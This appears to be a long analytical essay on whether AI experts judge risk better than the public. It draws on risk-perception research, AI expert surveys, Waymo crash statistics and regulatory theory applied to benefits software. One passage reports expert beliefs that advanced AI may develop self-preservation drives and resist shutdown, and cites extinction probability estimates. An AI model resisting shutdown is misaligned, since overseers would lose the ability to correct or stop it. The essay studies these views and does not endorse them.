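Little research supports the belief that experts judge risks more accurately than the public. In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) evaluated the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones didn't separate the effects of expertise from those of social and demographic differences.

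To see the second problem, suppose a researcher compares 50 nuclear engineers, nearly all of them well-paid, middle-aged men, with 50 members of the public. Men tend to rate risks lower than women do, and richer people lower than poorer people. The engineers' average risk rating would therefore be lower even if their training had taught them nothing about risk.

A few flawed studies could easily miss an expert advantage, so finding little evidence of one doesn't show that there isn't one. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) therefore ran a better test, comparing insurance underwriters with university students, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*. Participants in the 30-hazard study had been asked how "risky" things were, so anyone who took the word to mean more than deaths looked inaccurate. Wright and colleagues instead asked how likely people were to die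 of various conditions, and how likely they were to die if they already had the condition.

The underwriters did only slightly better on several measures. Both groups ranked the conditions quite well, but they overestimated the chance of dying and underestimated how much deadlier one condition was than another.

Insurers keep records of who dies of what, so underwriters have an unusually good opportunity to learn how common each cause of death is. AI experts have no such records for most of the harms that pollsters ask them about. It would be odd if their advantage over the public in judging those harms were much larger than the underwriters' advantage in judging causes of death.

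### Men and women who attend the same conferences

In Pew's survey, 63 per cent of male experts but only 36 per cent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. McClain and colleagues found a smaller difference among the public (22 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women). Male experts were also more likely to be more excited than concerned about AI (53 per cent, against 30 per cent of female experts) and to expect it to benefit them personally (81 against 64).

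About three-quarters of the experts were men. If only half had been, and men and women had answered as they did, the share of experts expecting a positive effect would have been about 50 per cent instead of 56:

0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 36 = 49.5

The figure for the public was 17 per cent, 39 points lower than for the experts. The higher share of men among the experts accounts for six or seven of those points. Female experts were also more hopeful than men in the general population. Gender therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

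Male and female experts may disagree because they work on different things. Pew's conferences covered ethics and social science as well as engineering, and someone who studies biased hiring software sees more of AI's failures than someone who works on speeding up chatbots. Women may also expect AI to serve them less well. Three-quarters of the experts said that people who design AI take men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, while 44 per cent said the same about women's perspectives.

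Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) shows that women in the general population have remained more negative than men about AI's future. In a Northeastern University study of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada, described by iAfrica, women saw AI as riskier than men did, particularly when its economic effects were unclear. If women were more worried only because they knew less about the technology, the clarity of its economic effects shouldn't matter so much.

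### The "white male effect"

Psychologists noticed a similar pattern long before they asked about AI. In 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans in which white men rated all 25 hazards as less risky than everyone else did. Researchers call this the white male effect, but it came from the roughly 30 per cent of white men who gave extremely low ratings. These men were richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of authorities than other people.

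They were educated, but being well informed may not be why they were calm. A 1997 study of scientists found that women in the physical sciences saw more risk in nuclear technology than their male colleagues did, so scientific training had not removed the difference.

The law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2007, which they called cultural cognition. They argued that people tend to believe claims about danger that fit the way of life they value. In a survey of about 1,800 Americans, the white men who were least worried about environmental dangers held hierarchical and individualistic views. Kahan argued that such men often owe their status to industries that others want to restrict, so accepting that those industries are dangerous would threaten that status.

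Knowledge doesn't necessarily bring people with different worldviews together. Kahan and colleagues found in 2012 that the Americans who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided along cultural lines over climate change. Well-informed people may just be better at defending what their side already believes.

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI experts share a worldview that makes AI look safe. Half of the experts in Pew's survey were Asian, and too few were Black or Hispanic for Pew to report their answers separately, so the survey can't show whether the white male effect exists among AI experts. Cultural cognition is still a plausible reason for some of their optimism, because someone who has built a career and a circle of friends around AI has a lot to lose by deciding it is dangerous.

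### Who pays the expert?

Among the experts Pew surveyed, 60 per cent of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, about the same as the public's 59 per cent. The figure was 39 per cent for experts at private companies.

Working for a company may make people think better of the industry. People who distrust AI companies are also less likely to join one, and employees may have seen careful safety work that outsiders haven't. Pew's figures fit all three explanations. But industry experts and academics had similar confidence in the government, which suggests that industry experts aren't just more trusting in general.

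Experts in other fields also disagree with each other. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the public about chemical risks. It found large differences between toxicologists and laypeople, but also between toxicologists in industry, academia and government. Slovic later wrote that the industry toxicologists tended to see chemicals as more benign. Toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health, so a layperson who doubted those studies would have agreed with some of the experts.

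Financial interest can't be the main reason for the gap in Pew's survey, since only about a fifth of its experts worked for private companies. Academics may have financial interests too, such as research grants from companies, and many of the students in the sample were presumably hoping for industry jobs, but these ties are weaker than a salary.

Some of the most pessimistic experts work for AI companies. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade (Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). A colleague had already resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per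 cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

Someone who gives up a job over such warnings probably believes them, although sceptics sometimes dismiss the warnings as a way to advertise how powerful a product is. But safety researchers chose their field partly because they were worried, so their estimates aren't a neutral reading of the evidence.

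### Is AI a tool or an agent?

Experts disagree about what kind of thing AI is as well as how dangerous it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs tended to cluster into two views. The first sees AI as a controllable tool, in which case future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second sees AI as an uncontrollable agent, in which case advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

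This disagreement affects how experts view delegation. Those who believe people can always turn an AI system off can be comfortable letting it act unless someone objects. The right to object would seem much less protective to an expert who expects an advanced system to resist being turned off.

The table shows average agreement with some of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

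| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
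| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry experts gave similar answers, which is further evidence that employers explain only some of the disagreement. The safety researchers' answers differed more, but there were very few of these researchers, probably seven, since all their averages are exact sevenths. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey.

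The two sets of beliefs are also less clearly defined than their labels suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so linked beliefs may share as little as 6 per cent of their variation. Since 77 per cent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

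Many experts knew little about safety research. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems more capable than people. Only 15 per cent of those who knew this concept well thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

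Field suggests that some experts dismiss the risks because they haven't read the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read it, which would produce the same correlation between reading and concern. The most concerned experts were also slightly less familiar with machine learning, so a sceptic could equally say that those experts worry because they don't understand the engineering.

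In a small experiment within Field's survey, participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages changed participants' views by a clearly detectable amount. But a few minutes' reading adds little knowledge, and 24 of the 111 participants had dropped out before the final part of the survey.

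About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general. But the survey shows a problem with saying that experts "know more about AI", because knowing more about machine learning is different from knowing more about AI safety, and the two may be linked to opposite views of the danger.

### How likely do AI researchers think catastrophe is?

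Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. One in ten participants gave outcomes in the range of extinction at least a 25 per cent chance, according to the technology site VentureBeat, although 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

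The researchers' answers weren't consistent. Grace and colleagues asked other participants a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question. But the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Perhaps the narrower question brought a more vivid story to mind. The figures are therefore better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

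The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk a similar question. The median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' estimate. These people had chosen to attend, so their answers don't show that the public and researchers differ by that much.

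Researchers may have become more pessimistic about AI since 2023. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If those responses are representative, most experts now agree with most of the American public about the pace of development, whatever they think of AI's benefits.

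### Who has predicted AI progress best?

Experts seem to be better than the public at predicting what AI will be able to do. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) expected far too little. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders, who have the clearest interest in talking up AI, were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts would have been a good guide for anyone who allowed some extra time.

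Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most forecasters did, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 per cent by September.

Experts also made some very inaccurate forecasts. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although confirming the result could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

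Epoch AI, a research group, found that forecasters did better at predicting AI results on several tests in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. They were predicting only about a year ahead, which is easier than predicting several years ahead.

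Todd's ranking also rests on less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. When AI research speeds up, scores in mathematics, programming and other subjects tend to rise together. Someone who expected fast progress in early 2025 was therefore likely to be right about most of the questions, and would have been wrong about most of them if progress had slowed, so the 18 months are closer to one test of the forecasters than to dozens.

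### Why good forecasts of capability aren't enough

A person can correctly predict what an AI system will do but misjudge how much harm it will cause. Suppose an engineer and a claimant each estimate the harm from 1,000 refusals by benefits software. They can multiply the number of wrongful refusals by the number of days each person goes without money as a result.

| Constructed example | Wrongful refusals | Days without money | Total days |
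|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's estimate | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Claimant's estimate | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| What happens | 10 | 30 | 300 |

Suppose an engineer predicts the error rate of an agency's software perfectly, while a claimant gets it badly wrong. The engineer assumes that the agency corrects mistakes within days, but the claimant knows how long appeals take. As a result, the engineer underestimates the harm by a factor of ten, while the claimant overestimates it by only a factor of three.

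Real forecasts have shown a similar gap between what AI can do and the effects it has. Most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, but most also expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd says they were right about that. Someone who predicted AI's abilities correctly but assumed the economy would change just as fast would have been wrong about the economy.

Forecasters also get quick feedback on capability, because companies publish new test scores every few weeks. They can learn from it, as Todd did when he found that his early forecasts were too slow. Nobody gets such feedback on extinction, and feedback on ordinary harms often comes late or not at all, as when a benefit claimant never disputes a wrong decision. So the experts' better record on capability is a reason to listen to them about what AI agents will soon be able to do, but a much weaker reason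 to accept their view of how much harm agents will cause in a benefit office.

### Driverless cars: authority with a safety record

Driverless taxis are a better test because the software already has the authority to drive, and its crashes can be compared with human drivers'. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis without human supervision in several American cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports results from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by insurers. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars travelled about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than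 human drivers* (2026).

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

Chance could have made the overall figure somewhat better or worse. If crashes happen independently, a count of 64 is compatible with a long-run average between about 49 and 82, which would make Waymo's crash rate between 60 and 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The Austin result means little because the cars had driven few miles there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weaker result in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

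Deciding which crashes to count was hard because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people don't report around half of their crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes reported across all the companies. Even if they had wrongly excluded half of Waymo's serious crashes, its true rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37 per cent below the human rate. The comparison may also make human drivers look better than they are, because people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would.

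According to Waymo's own more recent figures, by September 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). The company puts the reduction at 82 per cent (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). Together, the two numbers imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it is close to the 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes that the IIHS found.

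An earlier table from Waymo shows where the difference comes from. Its cars had 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 262 it would have expected from human drivers. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes (57 against 102). Many of the 57 were probably the other driver's fault, since the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front.

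Deaths are too rare for such a clear comparison. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. People were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer was:

−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

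Waymo has now driven almost that far. But one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and proving that the cars are much safer than people would take even longer. The national death rate is also too easy a target for a city taxi, because Americans die less often per mile on city streets than on country roads. So although the injury record is strong evidence, we can't yet conclude much about deaths.

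These results apply only to Waymo's driverless cars. Companies don't have to publish how many miles their cars drive, and only Waymo does, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Cars that need a person to watch the road have different risks, because drivers get bored and trust the software too much.

### How much safer must a driverless car be?

In an American Automobile Association survey in early 2025, 61 per cent of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13 per cent said they would trust one. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

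Experiments suggest that people would accept self-driving cars that are imperfect but far safer than the average driver. Peng Liu and colleagues asked people in China in 2019 how much risk they would accept, and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars are about three times as safe by the IIHS's count of crashes, and more than five times as safe by the company's count of injury crashes. They may therefore already meet this standard for injuries, but Liu and colleagues asked about deaths.

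Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 people and found that many would use a self-driving car only if it was extremely safe. One reason was a general aversion to algorithms. Another was that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is merely better than average seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

Most people can't be better than the typical driver, but some are right to want a car that is safer than average. The average includes drunk drivers and people who fall asleep at the wheel. A sober and careful driver who switched to a self-driving car that was only 10 per cent safer than average might well increase her risk, even though her city would be safer if everybody switched. This argument is weaker for a car that crashes 68 per cent less often, and it hardly applies to a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi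 with a driver she knows nothing about.

The experts who rated AI highly on driving in 2024 look closer to the truth than the public. But the evidence doesn't prove them right, because Pew asked whether AI would do better than people whose job is to drive, while the IIHS compared Waymo with drivers in general. Fear of "self-driving cars" in general is also more reasonable than fear of Waymo, because most companies don't publish the figures that could justify trust.

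A benefits agency could produce comparable figures by asking independent reviewers to investigate a random sample of refusals, some by software and some by officials, without telling them which were which. The reviewers would have to contact the claimants as well as read the files, or they would miss the same loans that the software missed.

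## Whose judgement should count when a government decides?

If claimants still want an official to decide after an audit has favoured the software, the government has to choose between the evidence and the public's wishes. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about this choice for decades, mostly in cases of pollution and other physical dangers. Several of the economists begin their arguments with the example of an imaginary town.

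### Happyville

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asked readers to imagine being the director of environmental protection in a community of 1,000 adults. A natural substance has contaminated the drinking water, and every resident believes it may explain the town's high cancer rate. Each would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's ten best risk assessors, some of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, have tested the substance and found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses than the residents receive. All ten would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

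Portney, an economist, asked what the yearly benefit of removing the substance would be. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which here gives $1,000,000. Someone who counts only the cancers prevented would say zero. Portney invited answers in between and didn't give his own.

For his second question, suppose a company had polluted the water, and a survey had found that residents would pay the same $1,000 each to clean it. Should a court make the company pay $1,000,000 a year in damages, even though the best assessors can find no danger? A reader who would let the residents buy a treatment plant may well hesitate here, because residents who spend their own money on reassurance harm nobody else, while the company would be forced to pay for a danger that probably doesn't exist.

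Restrictions on AI are usually closer to the second question. If the public insists that an official approve every benefit payment, claimants wait longer and taxpayers fund the official's salary, including those who don't fear the software.

Portney also made Happyville simpler than real cases by having all the experts agree and all the residents want the same thing. AI experts disagree with one another, and they have been better at predicting what AI can do than what harm it will cause. A government could therefore side with the experts in Happyville without having to side with AI experts.

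### A populist Director and a paternalistic one

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, modelled the puzzle formally with two kinds of Director. Both want the residents to be as well off as possible, but they judge this using different beliefs. The populist Director uses the residents' beliefs, so he counts the danger they think they face. The paternalistic Director uses his own, which in Happyville match the experts'. Neither can tell people what to drink, and the residents go on acting on their own beliefs.

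The populist Director would clean the water if the residents valued this enough. Salanié and Treich's main result is that the paternalistic Director may clean it too, even though he is sure the water is harmless, because he has to consider how frightened residents behave. For example, if they buy bottled water they don't need, cleaning the tap water would end that waste.

In a constructed example, each resident would pay $1,000, of which $300 is to avoid the cost of buying and carrying bottled water and $700 is to escape the danger she thinks remains when she cooks and washes. For the whole town, the populist Director counts a benefit of $1,000,000 and the paternalistic one counts $300,000. Both would approve a treatment plant that cost $200,000 a year, but only the populist would approve one that cost $600,000.

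A little algebra shows how the two calculations are related. (This is a simplified version, not Salanié and Treich's own equations.) A resident who drinks x litres of tap water gets ax − ½x² of enjoyment from it, so each extra litre is worth slightly less to her. She believes that each litre does her an amount of harm s, while the true harm is r. She stops when the next litre is worth no more than the harm she expects from it, so she drinks a − s litres. If cleaning the water removes both the real harm and her fear, the benefit is:

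Populist: ½a² − ½(a − s)²

Paternalist: ½a² − ½(a − r)² + ½(s − r)²

In the second line, ½a² − ½(a − r)² is the value of removing the real danger. This value is zero in Happyville because r is zero. The last term, ½(s − r)², is the value of ending mistaken behaviour. With a = 10 and s = 4, the resident drinks 6 litres instead of 10, and cleaning is worth 32 to the populist and 8 to the paternalist. If she is so frightened that she drinks none (s = 10), cleaning is worth 50 to both.

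Because the last term is squared, a resident who underestimates a danger by 4 adds as much to that term as one who overestimates it by 4. The first drinks too much and the second too little, and clean water helps them both. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* reports more generally that, in many situations, the best policy depends on how far apart the regulator's and the public's beliefs are, not on which of them thinks the risk is larger.

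Fear is also unpleasant in itself. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, therefore treats people's wellbeing as depending on the risk they perceive as well as the actual risk. *Real or Illusory?*, a set of case studies from north-west England, adds that worry about environmental hazards can affect people's mental and physical health, though professionals rarely treat that worry as their responsibility.

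The same reasoning can apply to benefits software. A claimant who distrusts it may not apply, or may spend days collecting unneeded documents. An official's approval would do some good if it reassured her, even if the official never caught an error.

That argument has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the reassurance working. Happyville's residents distrust officials, and if they distrusted the treatment plant too, they would keep buying bottled water and the paternalist's $300,000 would disappear. *Real or Illusory?* also warns that a precaution against a negligible risk can set off new worries. Second, a fake plant would do just as well as a real one if the residents believed it was real, because the water was already harmless. A government that reasoned this way about AI could justify a human sign-off that was only for show.

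### Sunstein's case for cost-benefit analysis

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks governments should rely mainly on expert estimates of costs and benefits. In *Misfearing* (Sunstein, 2006), he argues that people sometimes fear small dangers and sometimes ignore serious ones. Cost-benefit analysis can correct both mistakes. For example, an agency that counted wrongful refusals might find that a dull rule about bank deposits hurts more people than any of the failures that reach the news.

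Mistaken fear can kill people. Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2012), in *Behavioral Economics and Environmental Policy*, cite an estimate that as many as 2,300 people may have died on American roads because the attacks of 11 September 2001 led travellers to drive instead of fly. They also quote the economist Kip Viscusi, who calls reducing illusory fears instead of real risks "a form of statistical murder". On this view, a city that banned Waymo's taxis to calm its residents would be accepting more crashes.

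Experts can override people's stated wishes and still claim to respect what those people want. The economist John Harsanyi argued that governments should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were rational and fully informed. By that standard, a government could refuse to build Happyville's treatment plant, because the residents want to avoid cancer and the plant won't help them do that.

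Viscusi's charge depends on where the money would otherwise go. Somebody may die if Happyville takes $1,000,000 from its road-safety budget, but probably nobody will if the residents each give up a holiday instead.

Sunstein's approach also requires regulators who make fewer mistakes than the public. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, warn economists against taking this for granted. They think that planners, like everyone else, have "bounded rationality", a limited ability to work out what is best. Planners also rarely know enough about people's preferences and mistakes to find the best policy. Brookings' *Behavioral Public Choice* accuses the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, of giving more weight to the harm a new drug might do than to the good that patients miss while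 they wait.

Some critics think governments shouldn't correct people's judgements at all. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes two, Dudley and Mannix, who point out that governments don't overturn election results on the grounds that voters are irrational. The comparison is reasonable for things people buy for themselves, but weaker for rules that bind others. An election also settles who will govern, which is different from settling whether a substance causes cancer.

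Sometimes the frightened residents are right. In Flint, Michigan, the tap water smelled foul, and people connected showering with rashes and hair loss. State environmental officials repeatedly said there was nothing to worry about, according to The Guardian's *'Nothing to worry about. The water is fine'*, but the water was poisoning people. A resident can't easily tell from official statements whether she lives in Happyville or in Flint. It would help her to know that a campaign group's own assessors had tested the water and found no contamination. An AI company or a benefits agency could offer similar evidence by letting its critics choose who audits its software.

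### Slovic's defence of lay judgement

Slovic accepts that laypeople get facts wrong, but he argued in 1987 that their idea of risk is richer than experts' and includes legitimate concerns. *High impact low probability events* gives catastrophe, control and threats to future generations as examples of these concerns.

People can have any of these concerns without getting the numbers wrong. Suppose one program wrongly refuses 100 claimants a year, scattered across the country, and another has a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly refusing 10,000 claimants in a single city. The expected number of refusals is the same. A person can understand this and still prefer the first program, because food banks and landlords could cope with a few extra cases but not with 10,000 at once. An expert who treats the two programs as equally risky has also made a value judgement, and training in statistics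 gives her no special right to make it for everybody.

The public's risk ratings mix facts and values, which is a problem for Slovic. A government that simply followed the ratings would adopt any factual mistakes, for instance about how many people a nuclear accident could kill, along with the legitimate concerns.

Sunstein could accept Slovic's point and include the concerns in the calculation, for example by giving extra weight to catastrophes or to harms that people can't avoid. They would then disagree mainly about who should choose the weights. Slovic has the better argument there, because experts can't discover how much weight a catastrophe should get, though Sunstein has the better argument about who should estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

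### Is fear a mistake or a dispute about values?

Most analysts, according to a 1998 review that Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman cite, think that people disagree about risks because they understand the facts differently, not because they hold different values. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) dispute this in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. They argue that because people judge dangers by their values, a tendency called cultural cognition, a rule about risk also endorses one vision of society over another. Officials who treat the losing side's fear as an error are settling a dispute about values while appearing only to correct a miscalculation.

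In a 2005 blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Kahan calls Sunstein's account the "irrational weigher model" because Sunstein assumes that people try to weigh costs against benefits and do it badly.

Two taxpayers who argue about benefits software may really be arguing about values. One thinks the state should treat its poorest citizens as people it knows, and the other thinks it should apply the same rule to everyone as cheaply as possible. Each may believe whichever error rate suits their view, and a more accurate one would not settle their disagreement about values.

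Sunstein replies that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality. For instance, people often pick up false beliefs from those around them. He thinks a democracy should respond to people's values but not to the factual mistakes that come with them. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answer in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews affect experts' assessments too, and that officials who are genuinely committed to democracy may not dismiss popular fears as mere bounded rationality.

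An experiment that Kahan and others published in 2017 partly supports each side. Participants had to decide which conclusion a small table of invented results supported. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half got it right, and people who were good with numbers did better. When a similar table was about gun control, being good with numbers helped a great deal if the right answer suited people's politics, but little or not at all if it didn't.

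So people would not necessarily agree with the experts if they thought harder, which is a problem for anyone who justifies expert rule by what people would want on reflection. But the table did have a right answer, so, as Sunstein would say, participants who misread it for political reasons were still wrong.

Kahan and colleagues also offer a defence of Sunstein that he doesn't make himself. Open arguments about whose way of life the law should endorse can be divisive and illiberal. Technical talk of costs and benefits may let both sides accept a rule without either feeling that the law has condemned them. Kahan wrote in his blog post that this might be the knock-down defence of Sunstein's book, if there is one.

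The trouble with that defence is that somebody still has to decide, for example, whether wrongly refusing one claimant is worse than wrongly paying another. If claimants discover that officials made this choice and presented it as arithmetic, they will have good reason to distrust the next calculation.

### Who gave the software its power?

Everyone in this dispute is asking whose judgement leads to better rules. Another view is that people don't automatically have the right to decide just because they would decide best. A retired judge may be wiser than the sitting judge, for example, but she no longer has the authority to pass sentence.

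On this view, people subject to a power must be able to authorise it, normally through an elected legislature, and to contest both the rule and how it is applied to them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is not free if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if that person is kind and never does. A claimant would be in that position if her income depended on software that no parliament had approved and no court could review, however accurate the software was.

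Authority over a benefit claim passes from voters to parliament, then to a ministry and its officials, and perhaps from them to software. Nobody can pass on more power than they received. A law that lets an official refuse a claim after considering the applicant's circumstances does not clearly let the ministry replace that official with software. New Zealand's dispute over a general power to automate was partly about this limit on delegation, so lower error rates could not have settled it.

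Being able to contest decisions can also improve them. *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure*, a study of drinking-water systems in California, found that weak electoral accountability draws investment away from the places where it would do the most good. A fair process can make people more willing to accept a burden. Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman describe a Swiss survey about where to put nuclear waste. People were more willing to take it if the process was impartial and they were kept informed and asked for their consent.

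One good objection to this view, too, is that a majority can authorise a scheme that treats claimants badly. Another is that voters can't approve every threshold and software update. If they had to, an agency would need a new law to stop counting a loan from a cousin as income. A more workable version would have the legislature decide which kinds of decision software may make and at what level of delegation, and leave the technical settings to the agency.

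Even then, authorisation doesn't show that a system works. Parliament can lawfully approve software that makes thousands of mistakes, so the government would still need experts to measure the error rate. But on this view, a low error rate doesn't entitle the experts to authorise the software themselves.

### What is a signature worth?

A hypothetical example shows how a disagreement about facts differs from one about values. An agency is considering whether an official should sign off each decision its software makes. Sign-off would cost £2 per decision, and each error costs £1,000. Experts think sign-off prevents one error in every 1,000 decisions, which would make it worth £1 per decision. The public thinks it prevents five, which would make it worth £5.

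Some people also value having a named person who answers for the decision, regardless of how many errors that person catches. Suppose this is worth £1.50 per decision.

| Constructed figures, per decision | Errors prevented | Accountability | Total benefit | Benefit minus £2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, errors only | £1 | – | £1 | −£1 |
| Public, errors only | £5 | – | £5 | +£3 |
| Experts' estimate, with accountability | £1 | £1.50 | £2.50 | +£0.50 |
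| Public's estimate, with accountability | £5 | £1.50 | £6.50 | +£4.50 |

If only errors matter, experts and the public disagree about how many errors sign-off prevents, and an audit could settle that. Sign-off is worthwhile if it prevents at least two errors per 1,000 decisions. If the audit found that it prevented only one, the public would have been wrong, and the agency could drop the requirement.

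If we count accountability as a benefit, sign-off is worth its cost even on the experts' estimate, because it would need to prevent only one error in every 2,000 decisions to cover the remaining 50p. But a person who thinks accountability is worth 40p would still oppose sign-off. She could agree on every fact with someone who values it at £1.50, so no audit could settle which of them is right.

The public may also overestimate the software's danger without overvaluing the sign-off. Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman point out that people who overestimate a risk don't necessarily overestimate how much a measure would reduce it. Someone might think the software makes 50 errors per 1,000 decisions when it makes 10, and still be right that an official would catch one of them.

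The £1.50 would be hard to measure. The agency could ask claimants how much longer they would wait for an official who made exactly as many errors as the software. But some would choose the official because they didn't believe the stated error rate, and the agency would then count their worry about errors twice. If officials approve refusals without properly checking them, sign-off might provide neither of the benefits in the table.

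The £1,000 figure also involves a judgement, because the agency has to decide how to count different losses. After a month without payment, one claimant may have lost some of her savings and another her flat.

### Experts who disagree

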